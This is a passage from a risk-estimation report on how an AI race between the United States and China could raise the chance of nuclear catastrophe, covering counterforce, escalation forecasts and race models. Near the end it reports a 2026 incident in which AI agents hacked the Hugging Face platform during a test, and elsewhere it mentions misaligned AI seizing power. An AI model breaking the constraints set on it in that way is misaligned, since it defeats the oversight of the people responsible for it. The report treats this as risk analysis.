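Submarines are the hardest to find. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Searchers mostly rely on low-frequency sound, which travels far but becomes distorted, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite searches for wakes. But underwater drones have little endurance, and an enemy could sabotage sensors in its own waters or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines. The attacker also has to find every submarine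 at the same time. If ten are at sea and it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is about 60 per cent, and one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

Mobile missiles are easier targets for AI. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China shows its launchers in parades, so there is plenty of material to train a system to recognise them. The system would only need to narrow each launcher's location to an area small enough to destroy with nuclear weapons. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks.

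A missile defence system has less than half an hour to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys, which cost far less than interceptors. AI might help recognise decoys, but the enemy can manipulate its own missile tests to mislead the system. Winter-Levy estimates that a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years.

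An attacker could also try to disable the enemy's command networks. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. Attackers could not test their software on the real networks without appearing to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

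Fearon makes a similar case in a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, citing Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from so many sensors well enough to locate a whole arsenal. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could hunt them.

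Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives the technical case that a disarming strike could become possible in the mid-2030s. It assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile missiles in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. The attacker then has to find only those submarines and hit known, fixed targets before the enemy can respond. Missiles from nearby submarines or from orbit would arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess an attack and order a reply.

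Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived an attack. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each missile would stop 96 per cent of them, but eleven missiles would use up all the interceptors. Pimpale argues that AI could reduce the cost of design and production enough to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit within a normal superpower defence budget. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads and reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

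The two sides disagree mainly about whether countermeasures would keep pace with advances in weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each advance to meet a countermeasure, as it has for eighty years, though Lalwani concedes that very fast AI progress could change the calculation. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a leader with better AI could improve its weapons faster than its rival could adapt, and estimates that this would take two to five years after the leader gained a sufficient lead. The danger Pimpale describes therefore depends on a large lead, and Pimpale estimates the current American lead at seven months.

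Pimpale's dates for AI progress already look late. The scenario has AI completing tasks that take several days in the early 2030s, but public models could already complete 27-hour tasks with a 50 per cent success rate in November 2026. Even with better AI, though, the attacker would still have to build and launch 100,000 interceptors, which a rival would probably notice. The rival could then send its mobile missiles and submarines out on patrol within weeks, spoiling the surprise the plan depends on. A disarming strike that leaders could trust therefore seems unlikely within a window of a few years. A partial improvement, enough to lower F/S but not bring it near zero, is much more likely.

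### How fear changes launch doctrine

A partial improvement is enough to make a crisis more dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is improbable, because no leader would trust it and few would have a reason to try. The more likely danger is that in an intense crisis each side fears the other is about to strike. In the same volume, the editors describe Brundage's warning that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. That belief may be false, as it was during the "window of vulnerability".

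A government that fears a first strike can protect its ability to retaliate by hiding its weapons better, building more of them, or planning to launch them sooner. New submarines take many years to build, but a state that already has a warning system can change its launch doctrine with an order, so this is the quickest option when time is short. It is also the most dangerous, because a state that plans to launch on warning, before its weapons can be destroyed, may fire them in response to a false alarm.

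China has long kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. According to the US Defense Department, it is now developing what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike", which amounts to launch on warning. When Barrett and colleagues modeled lower alert levels, the risk was roughly proportional to the time that the two countries in the model spent ready to launch. This suggests that if only the United States might launch by mistake today, a Chinese switch to launch on warning would about double the inadvertent risk between the United States and China, even with no extra crises. If the crisis rate also tripled, m for that pair would rise to about 4. New warning systems may also have more false alarms than the American ones did by 1977, after nearly two decades in operation.

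AI in the warning system could make mistakes less or more likely. If it cut the average time needed to explain an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the chance that an apparent land-based missile was still unexplained after 16 minutes would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The chance would barely change for an apparent missile from a nearby submarine, which leaves no time to investigate. But governments might respond to faster analysis by shortening the time they allow for a decision.

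How much risk countries accept in adding AI to nuclear systems depends partly on what they think their rivals are doing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, shape the risks they will take. The usual safeguard is to keep a person in charge of every launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on how to define or enforce it. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the risk is considerable even though people make every decision.

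### How experts think a conflict would escalate

The escalation probability e applies once one state has attacked the other's project. The Carnegie Endowment study of nuclear forecasting shows how little experts agree about what happens after the first deaths.

The researchers held three workshops in 2024, on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and professional forecasters. They considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of moving up from each of these levels to the next:

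1. A further 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state.

Participants could also give a probability for skipping levels. Small differences in the probability of each step produce very large differences in the probability of reaching the top level. Five steps with a 30 per cent chance each give 0.24 per cent, while five steps at 10 per cent give 0.001 per cent. In practice the differences were much larger. For one of the crises with China, estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state varied by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's numbers implied such an attack after about 11 seconds on average, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000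 times the age of the universe. Expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

Individual participants were also much more confident than their disagreement with one another justified. On average, each gave a 70 to 75 per cent probability that an all-out war would follow the path through the levels that they thought most likely. But for every crisis, participants chose at least five different paths as the most likely.

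Participants agreed more about two other questions. They estimated that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it would do so before 100 people had died. The switch to a more dangerous launch posture could therefore come early, perhaps within hours of an attack on a data centre. Most participants were also optimistic that a nuclear war could be stopped once it had begun. In about two thirds of the forecasts, a nuclear war was most likely to end after regional use by the adversary and least likely to reach an American state.

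That optimism matters because e counts only catastrophes. The Carnegie researchers count any nuclear explosion outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, including a test over the open sea. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for nuclear use to begin, but neither would kill close to 10 million people. An estimator who takes e directly from forecasts of "nuclear use" will overestimate it.

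Governments have used estimates of this kind in a real war. The study cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that American intelligence in autumn 2022 put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops in November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states

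Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly at least six times:

- Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea from 1950 to 1953.
- Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969.
- India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999.
- Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan in 2019, and Pakistan responded with air strikes of its own.
- Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in 2020.
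- India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days in May 2025.

None of these six conflicts became nuclear. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of escalation is therefore 39 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior gives a best estimate of 0.5 / 7, or about 7 per cent. Only the conflicts of 2019 and 2025 involved air or missile strikes deep in the other country, as an attack on an AI project probably would. With only those two cases, the best estimate is 0.5 / 3, or 17 per cent, most of which comes from the prior.

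States without nuclear weapons have also attacked nuclear-armed ones. The most informative case is Ukraine's war with Russia. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that watches for nuclear missiles, and a year later others destroyed Russian strategic bombers. Barrett and colleagues quote a description of Russian doctrine under which an attack on key parts of the early warning system could justify a first strike. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Written doctrine therefore overstates the chance of escalation in at least some cases, though Russia might have responded very differently to the same attack by the United States.

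The record of these conflicts probably understates the danger of a strike on an AI project in some respects. In most of them, both governments limited the fighting and could accept the result. But a state that attacks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage thinks its survival is at stake, and it may have to attack again if the first raid fails. The victim would also struggle to tell, before the missiles landed, whether those heading for a data centre carried conventional or nuclear warheads.

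### War games played by AI

Some researchers have begun to replace human players in war games with language models, which can play the same conflict hundreds of times. Heritage Foundation (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play several versions of a conflict between the United States and China 100 times each. In one version, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5 per cent of runs. China won in 32 per cent of runs, and 24 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement.

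This is weak evidence about human leaders, because a hundred runs of one model are more like one player answering the same question a hundred times than a hundred presidents each answering it once. Five cases in a hundred are statistically compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 11 per cent, but that range describes only how GPT-5.1 behaves with those instructions, and another model or wording could give a very different rate. The model also learned from what people write about nuclear war, and it faces no consequences for starting one. Such games may reveal a path to war that planners have overlooked, but their results should not change the estimate of e.

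### Working ranges for m and e

For a pair of states in the race, a reasonable range for m is 1 to 5, with a central value of 2. The central value corresponds to three times the crisis rate. The upper end corresponds to nine times the crisis rate, or to a smaller increase combined with a move to launch on warning. m could fall below 1 if the race makes both governments more careful, but in this model preventing every crisis would only halve the risk, because the other half comes from calm periods.

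For a missile or bomb attack on a nuclear-armed rival's project, a reasonable range for e is 1 to 30 per cent, with a central value of 5 per cent. The historical cases suggest a 7 to 17 per cent chance of some nuclear use. If half of such uses grew into a catastrophe, as Hellman's model implies for full-scale war, e would be 3.5 to 8.5 per cent. The upper end of the range, 30 per cent, is close to Kennedy's lower odds for the Cuban crisis and to the chance of war per crisis that the mean results of Barrett and colleagues imply. The lower end, 1 per cent, is about half of Hu and colleagues' figure for a nuclear exchange after an attack on Taiwan, a figure that leaves out the direct effects of the fighting.

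The probability that a cyberattack or covert sabotage leads to nuclear war is much lower, perhaps 0.1 to 2 per cent, with a central value of 0.5 per cent. Nuclear-armed states routinely break into each other's networks, and none of these intrusions has led to nuclear use. The upper end allows for an attack on a data centre that spreads to military networks, or that a government mistakes for an attempt to blind its warning system. Officers could make that mistake in a crisis if they treat a lost sensor as a sign of attack, even if the attacker did not intend to affect nuclear systems.

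## Catastrophes caused by the technology itself

A race can end in catastrophe without a war. The winner might lose control of its AI, or someone might use the technology to make a biological weapon. The inputs so far (b, m, d, s and e) cover only nuclear war, so an estimate of total catastrophic risk needs a separate term for accidents, misuse and loss of control.

*Against racing to AGI* lists five routes to catastrophe, and only preventive war belongs to the chain of events already described. In the others, AI systems with the wrong goals seize power, a group that controls AI uses it to dominate everyone else, rapid disruptions weaken societies until they collapse, or people gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. The paper argues that these routes rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Not all of them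 would necessarily kill 10 million people and so count as catastrophes here. A gradual loss of control, for example, would be a disaster but might leave everyone alive. An AI error that starts a nuclear war would count, but it belongs in m or e, and the estimator should not enter it twice.

### Why a race raises the risk

Rendall and colleagues say that a race carries three risks: being overtaken, war, and losing control of AI. Being overtaken kills nobody by itself, but fear of it makes the other two more likely. They argue that racing leaves less time for the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and takes money and researchers away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to share safety research.

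The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 per cent.

There are two serious replies. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, which a country in a close contest cannot do. Others think that safety research depends on having advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay the research too. Even if both replies fail, only the risk added by the race should be attributed to it. If AI built without a race would carry a 4 per cent risk and a race raises that to 10 per cent, the race adds 6 percentage points.

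### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed when N teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and K and chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus z, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability z and causes a disaster with probability 1 − z.

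Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − H, where H is the enmity between teams. A team does not care which team wins if H is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if H is 1. K measures the importance of skill. When K is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and cutting corners gains little.

Take two teams with H and K both at 1, and suppose that neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If both choose the same z, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × z. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, which costs 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays as long as z is above 0.5, and both teams stop there. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, teams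 that know nothing about skill choose

z = K / (H × N)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The calculation changes if everybody can see that the leader's skill is 0.3 above the runner-up's. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's, and at full enmity it will do so whenever that leaves it any chance of a safe success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In this version, the leader's safety is the skill gap divided by H, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same case and three variations.

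| Race | Chance of disaster if no team knows any skill level | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, H = 1, K = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill twice as important | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In all these cases, more enmity makes disaster more likely and a greater role for skill makes it less likely. More teams also generally raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams cut safety, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With H at 0.5 and K at 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

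These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that no team can decline to race. It is also unclear how many teams to include. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, which would put the risk in the simplest version of the model at 99 per cent, but very few of those projects could have won. The more useful result is that a leader that is barely ahead has little room for safety precautions. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead, but it also shows the danger of the present lead, which is only months long.

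An experiment offers some evidence that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

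The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a disaster that everyone would share.

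### Whether fear of disaster restrains the racers

One might expect governments to slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they will not. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Let V be its value to the winner, z the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and R the harm that a catastrophe does to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

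Deploying first: z × V − (1 − z) × R − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − z) × R

The harm from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever V is greater than I / z, no matter how large R is.

Suppose V is 100, z is 0.5, I is 10 and R is 200. Deploying is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. It would deploy at any V above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If R rises to 2,000, the region stretches from 20 to 2,020. Nobody deploys any sooner, but far more of the deployments that happen have a negative expected value.

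Greater fear can even speed up the race if each state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, because R then no longer cancels. A state that puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 gains an extra 0.1 × R from going first. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow anyone down unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could do so by sharing the prize. In the example, if the loser were sure of about 48 per cent of the value, a state would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both states together.

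Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, the slower state is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm R. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays only if

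(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > R

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. If R is 10, each state accelerates whatever the other does, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If R is 40, a state that breaks away from mutual restraint gains 24 and loses 40, so restraint is stable.

But mutual racing is stable too. Once the rival has accelerated, both states will suffer R whether or not the other state joins the race, and joining still gains that state 24. R cancels here as it does in Tan's model. Tan, however, assumes that if a state holds back, the rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous system, so restraint cannot prevent the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues allow the rival to hold back as well, and restraint by both prevents the catastrophe.

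Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes states that have not yet started racing and Tan's model describes a race already under way. That is fair, but a race can go on for years before anyone can deploy AGI. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence even now. If they are right, the RAND model fits the present better, and Tan's model fits the last months of a close race.

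A repeated version of the RAND model shows how one situation could turn into the other. Suppose R is 10, so accelerating brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives in the current round, but cautious development yields 1 more in every round without AGI. Restraint is stable if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 20 per cent. So an agreement that holds while AGI looks distant may collapse as AGI gets closer. Restraint is also harder to sustain if accelerating yields more before AGI arrives, as it well might for a company with products to sell.

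Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge. The hazard rises with the gap. If the leader pauses, safety can catch up, which reduces the danger even if the other firm is still racing to draw level. If the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and at high levels the firms do not race indefinitely. The size of the danger does restrain firms in this model, even though they care only about profits.

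In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the two firms do better if both keep AI in pace with safety, provided the annual hazard exceeds the profit growth they give up. If profits would grow by 30 per cent a year with racing and 20 per cent with keeping pace, the hazard has to be above 10 per cent a year. In this example, self-interest favours caution only when the risk is very high, although a firm that also cared about harm to other people would slow down at a lower risk.

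Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use the knowledge only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Governments and companies can respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result. But Tan warns that reliable monitoring could also set off a final sprint, in which a state that is behind sees its rival about to win and deploys an unsafe system first.

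### The 15 per cent figure

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence, described in the section on length, assigns a safety level of 1 to a state that pauses and 0.85 to a state that races. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The figure of 15 per cent is based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on that scale, and an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The 15 per cent figure lies within this range, but it is not the result of a calculation. The share of researchers who think a risk is at least 10 per cent is not a probability of disaster. The surveys also asked about advanced AI in general, with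 or without a race, and some of the outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, could happen without killing 10 million people.

The number affects the model's results in two ways, because the model treats the safety a racing state gives up as the speed it gains. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause. It applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with technological uncertainty at its lower value of 0.1.

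| Risk from racing | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep but makes a state less willing to pause alone, since a racing rival would gain more speed. The harm does not cancel out completely in this model, because a state that pauses alone might still win. At a risk of 15 per cent, it has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equally capable rival that races.

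A reasonable range for the risk from the technology itself is 1 to 15 per cent per race, with a central value of 5 per cent, the usual survey median for extinction. The upper end is the moratorium model's figure, though many AI researchers would go higher. The lower end suits someone who finds the arguments about loss of control weak but cannot rule them out. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and they deserve less confidence than the range for b.

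### Adding the risks together

Let p₁ be the chance of a nuclear catastrophe during the race and p₂ the chance of a catastrophe caused by the technology. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If p₁ is 5 per cent and p₂ is 10 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 per cent, slightly less than their sum of 15 per cent.

Nuclear and technological catastrophes are not independent, because a nuclear war may destroy the project or the industry behind it and so prevent an accident. The formula remains exact if p₂ means the chance of a technological catastrophe given that no nuclear one happens. An attack that stops the project without causing a nuclear war also lowers p₂, but not by much. If the chance of a missile strike is 5 per cent and half of all strikes end the project permanently, p₂ falls from 10 to 9.75 per cent. A strike that only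 delays the project may not lower p₂ at all, since a government at war is even less willing to wait for safety tests.

Fear of an accident can also cause a war. In the section on attacks, Chinese leaders who gave each of three beliefs about American AI an 80 per cent probability put their expected loss at 51, below the 60 needed to justify a missile strike. If they also see a 20 per cent chance that the Americans will lose control of their AI, and think that would be as bad as nuclear war, at 100, their expected loss rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 51, or 61, which is enough to justify the strike. This raises p₁ even if the leaders are wrong about the danger.

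Including such effects in p₁ and p₂ matters more than knowing how strongly the two catastrophes are correlated. If p₁ is 5 per cent and p₂ is 10 per cent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is between 10 and 15 per cent whatever the correlation, so the 14.5 per cent obtained by assuming independence is already close to the maximum. But if fear of an accident raises p₁ from 5 to 8 per cent, the same calculation gives 17.2 per cent.

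### Turning the risk into an annual rate

The risk from the technology is mostly a one-off risk from deploying a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Its annual rate therefore depends on how the estimator spreads the total risk over the period being studied.

It is better to multiply the risk by each year's chance of deployment than to spread it evenly, which puts the danger in the wrong years. This table does so for a risk of 10 per cent, with invented chances of deployment.

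| Year of the window | Chance of deployment | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 35% | 3.5% |

The chances of deployment add up to 100 per cent here, so the total risk is 10 per cent. If the race had a 40 per cent chance of ending in failure or an agreement before anyone deployed such a system, the total risk would be 6 per cent.

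Deployment in this sense includes use inside a company. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The incident happened during a test, so a public release date may be too late a starting point.

Part of the risk may continue after deployment. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI catastrophes could happen at several stages, including long after the first AGI, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the hazard lasts as long as AI stays ahead of safety, even during a pause. If a system carries a 10 per cent risk when first deployed and a further 1 per cent a year for the ten years that safety research needs to catch up, the total is about 19 per cent. Almost half of that could come after the leader has succeeded and the race window has closed, so an estimate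 that covers only the window would omit it. The estimator should count any catastrophe that results from a deployment during the window, and say how many years afterwards the count runs.

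## Combining the parts into one estimate

The combined estimate consists of a continuing risk of m × b a year, for as long as the race window lasts, from crises and false alarms, and a one-off risk of d × s × e from an attack on the leading project.

Getting through the window means escaping both risks, so

Window probability = 1 − (1 − d × s × e) × exp(−m × b × T)

Spread over the T years of the window, the same risk gives an average annual rate:

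Annual rate = m × b + [−ln(1 − d × s × e)] / T

When the one-off risk is small, the second term is close to d × s × e divided by T.

### The central case

The inputs are illustrative. The background risk b is 0.24 per cent a year, m is 2, d is 0.6 and s is 0.05, all central values from the earlier sections. T is five years, which allows two to three years of warning and leaves the rest for the leader to turn a breakthrough into a decisive advantage. The escalation probability e is 0.3, the top of its working range.

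1. The one-off risk is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent.
2. Spread over five years, it comes to 0.18 per cent a year.
3. The continuing risk is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 per cent a year.
4. The annual rate is 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 per cent, about 2.75 times the background rate.
5. The window probability is 1 − 0.991 × exp(−0.024), or 3.3 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such windows, rivals would detect the project in time in 600 and attack it in 30, and 9 of those attacks would become nuclear catastrophes. Crises and false alarms would cause a catastrophe in about 24 windows, compared with 12 if there were no race.

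At the high value of e, a missile strike on an AI project is about as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis was by the lower of Kennedy's odds. Past fighting between nuclear-armed states supports a value nearer 5 per cent, although most of those governments could have tolerated losing. With e at 5 per cent, the central case falls to 0.51 per cent a year and 2.5 per cent in all. Those figures are the better choice for anyone who trusts the historical record.

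*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, cites a war game in which states losing the race regularly went to war. This is a weak reason to raise s above 5 per cent, because players in a game risk nothing by attacking.

An m of 2 is generous when it applies to the whole of b. Williams and colleagues asked experts about a clash between China and the United States that killed 500 people. The median expert put the chance of such a clash by 2030 at 10 per cent, and would have multiplied the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 1.8 if it happened. That implies a 9 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2045 with a clash and 4.6 per cent without one. In the central case, doubling b adds 1.2 percentage points over five years. For such clashes alone to add that much, the race would have to raise their probability by about 27 percentage points. If m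 doubles only the US–Chinese share of b, which is about an eighth, the central case comes to 0.45 per cent a year, or 2.2 per cent over five years.

The annual rate is also an average. If the rival could not learn enough to attack until the last two years, the total would be the same, but the rate would be 0.48 per cent in each of the first three years and 0.93 per cent in each of the last two.

### Low and high cases

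| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk (b), per cent a year | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Crisis multiplier (m) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Window length (T), years | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Detection probability (d) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Attack probability (s) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Escalation probability (e) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| One-off risk from an attack, per cent | 0.03 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Annual rate, per cent | 0.05 | 0.66 | 12 |
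| Window probability, per cent | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22 |

In the low case, the race hardly matters because nearly all of the 0.5 per cent is background risk that would have built up over ten years anyway. In the high case, the race multiplies the annual rate by 12, and more than half of the resulting rate comes from the possibility of an attack. The rate is then too high to equal the annual probability, which is 11.5 per cent.

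The high case exceeds the working ranges for both s and e. Its s of 0.3 lies between the attack rate for all serious nuclear programmes (20 per cent) and the rate for those that a government seriously considered attacking (40 per cent). Almost none of those targets had nuclear weapons. The high case's e of 0.5 is Kennedy's higher estimate for Cuba. The low case also uses a fairly high e, ten times the bottom of the working range, but its s is so small that this makes little difference.

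The annual rates in the low and high cases differ by a factor of about 230. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out a broader model of how nuclear wars begin but chose not to fill in the numbers, because doing so would take considerable guesswork and probably give a badly mistaken answer. That is a fair objection to relying on any single row of results. The three cases are more useful for working backwards, since someone who believes the risk is 12 per cent a year can see roughly which inputs would produce that figure.

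### Adding the risk from the technology

Suppose the technology itself carries a one-off risk of 2 per cent, given that no nuclear catastrophe happens first. In the central case, the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe is 0.9675 × 0.98, or 0.948. The total risk rises from 3.3 to 5.2 per cent and the annual rate from 0.66 to about 1.1 per cent.

Two per cent is near the bottom of the previous section's range of 1 to 15 per cent. At that section's central value of 5 per cent, the total would be 8.1 per cent and the annual rate 1.7 per cent, and the technology would account for more of the risk than nuclear war. Estimators should therefore report the nuclear and technological parts separately, so that a reader can accept one and reject the other.

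### Counting the race twice

The most likely mistake in the central case is in b, because the experts who gave a 5 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 may already have allowed for a race. To check, the estimator can apply the finished estimate to the experts' whole forecast period and compare the result with their forecast. Five years at an annual risk of 0.66 per cent and sixteen at 0.24 per cent give a total risk of 6.9 per cent, well above the experts' 5 per cent.

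If the experts fully expected this race, b must be about 0.16 per cent to give a total of 5 per cent. The rate during the race is then 0.51 per cent a year, and the window probability falls from 3.3 to 2.5 per cent. If they thought a race was possible but uncertain, the window probability should be between 2.5 and 3.3 per cent.

Double counting can also arise through m. The median expert would have raised the forecast of catastrophe by a factor of 2.3 on learning that China would invade Taiwan, but Williams and colleagues warn against reading such changes as the effect of the event. An invasion would also reveal that relations were worse, or China's leaders bolder, than the expert had thought. An estimator who uses 2.3 as the effect of a crisis that the race provokes attributes to the race some danger that already existed.

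### Mistaking a total for an annual rate

The central total of 3.3 per cent covers five years. Someone who reads it as an annual figure will conclude that the five-year risk is 15 per cent. A similar mistake is harder to spot inside the calculation, where the one-off risk of 0.9 per cent looks like an annual figure. Adding it to the annual risk of 0.48 per cent from crises gives about 1.4 per cent a year, twice the correct rate.

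Changing T, the length of the window in years, helps show whether the one-off part of the risk was divided by T. If part of the risk is one-off, a longer window must lower the average annual rate, so a rate that stays the same probably means the division was missed. Another check is to convert the annual rate back into a risk for the whole window. A rate of 1.4 per cent a year over five years gives about 7 per cent, which does not match the 3.3 per cent from the formula for the window.

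Baum and colleagues recommend stating both the event and the time period, such as the chance that tensions between North Korea and the United States lead to nuclear war in a particular year. Readers cannot check a figure that doesn't specify a time period.

### Leaving out paths to war

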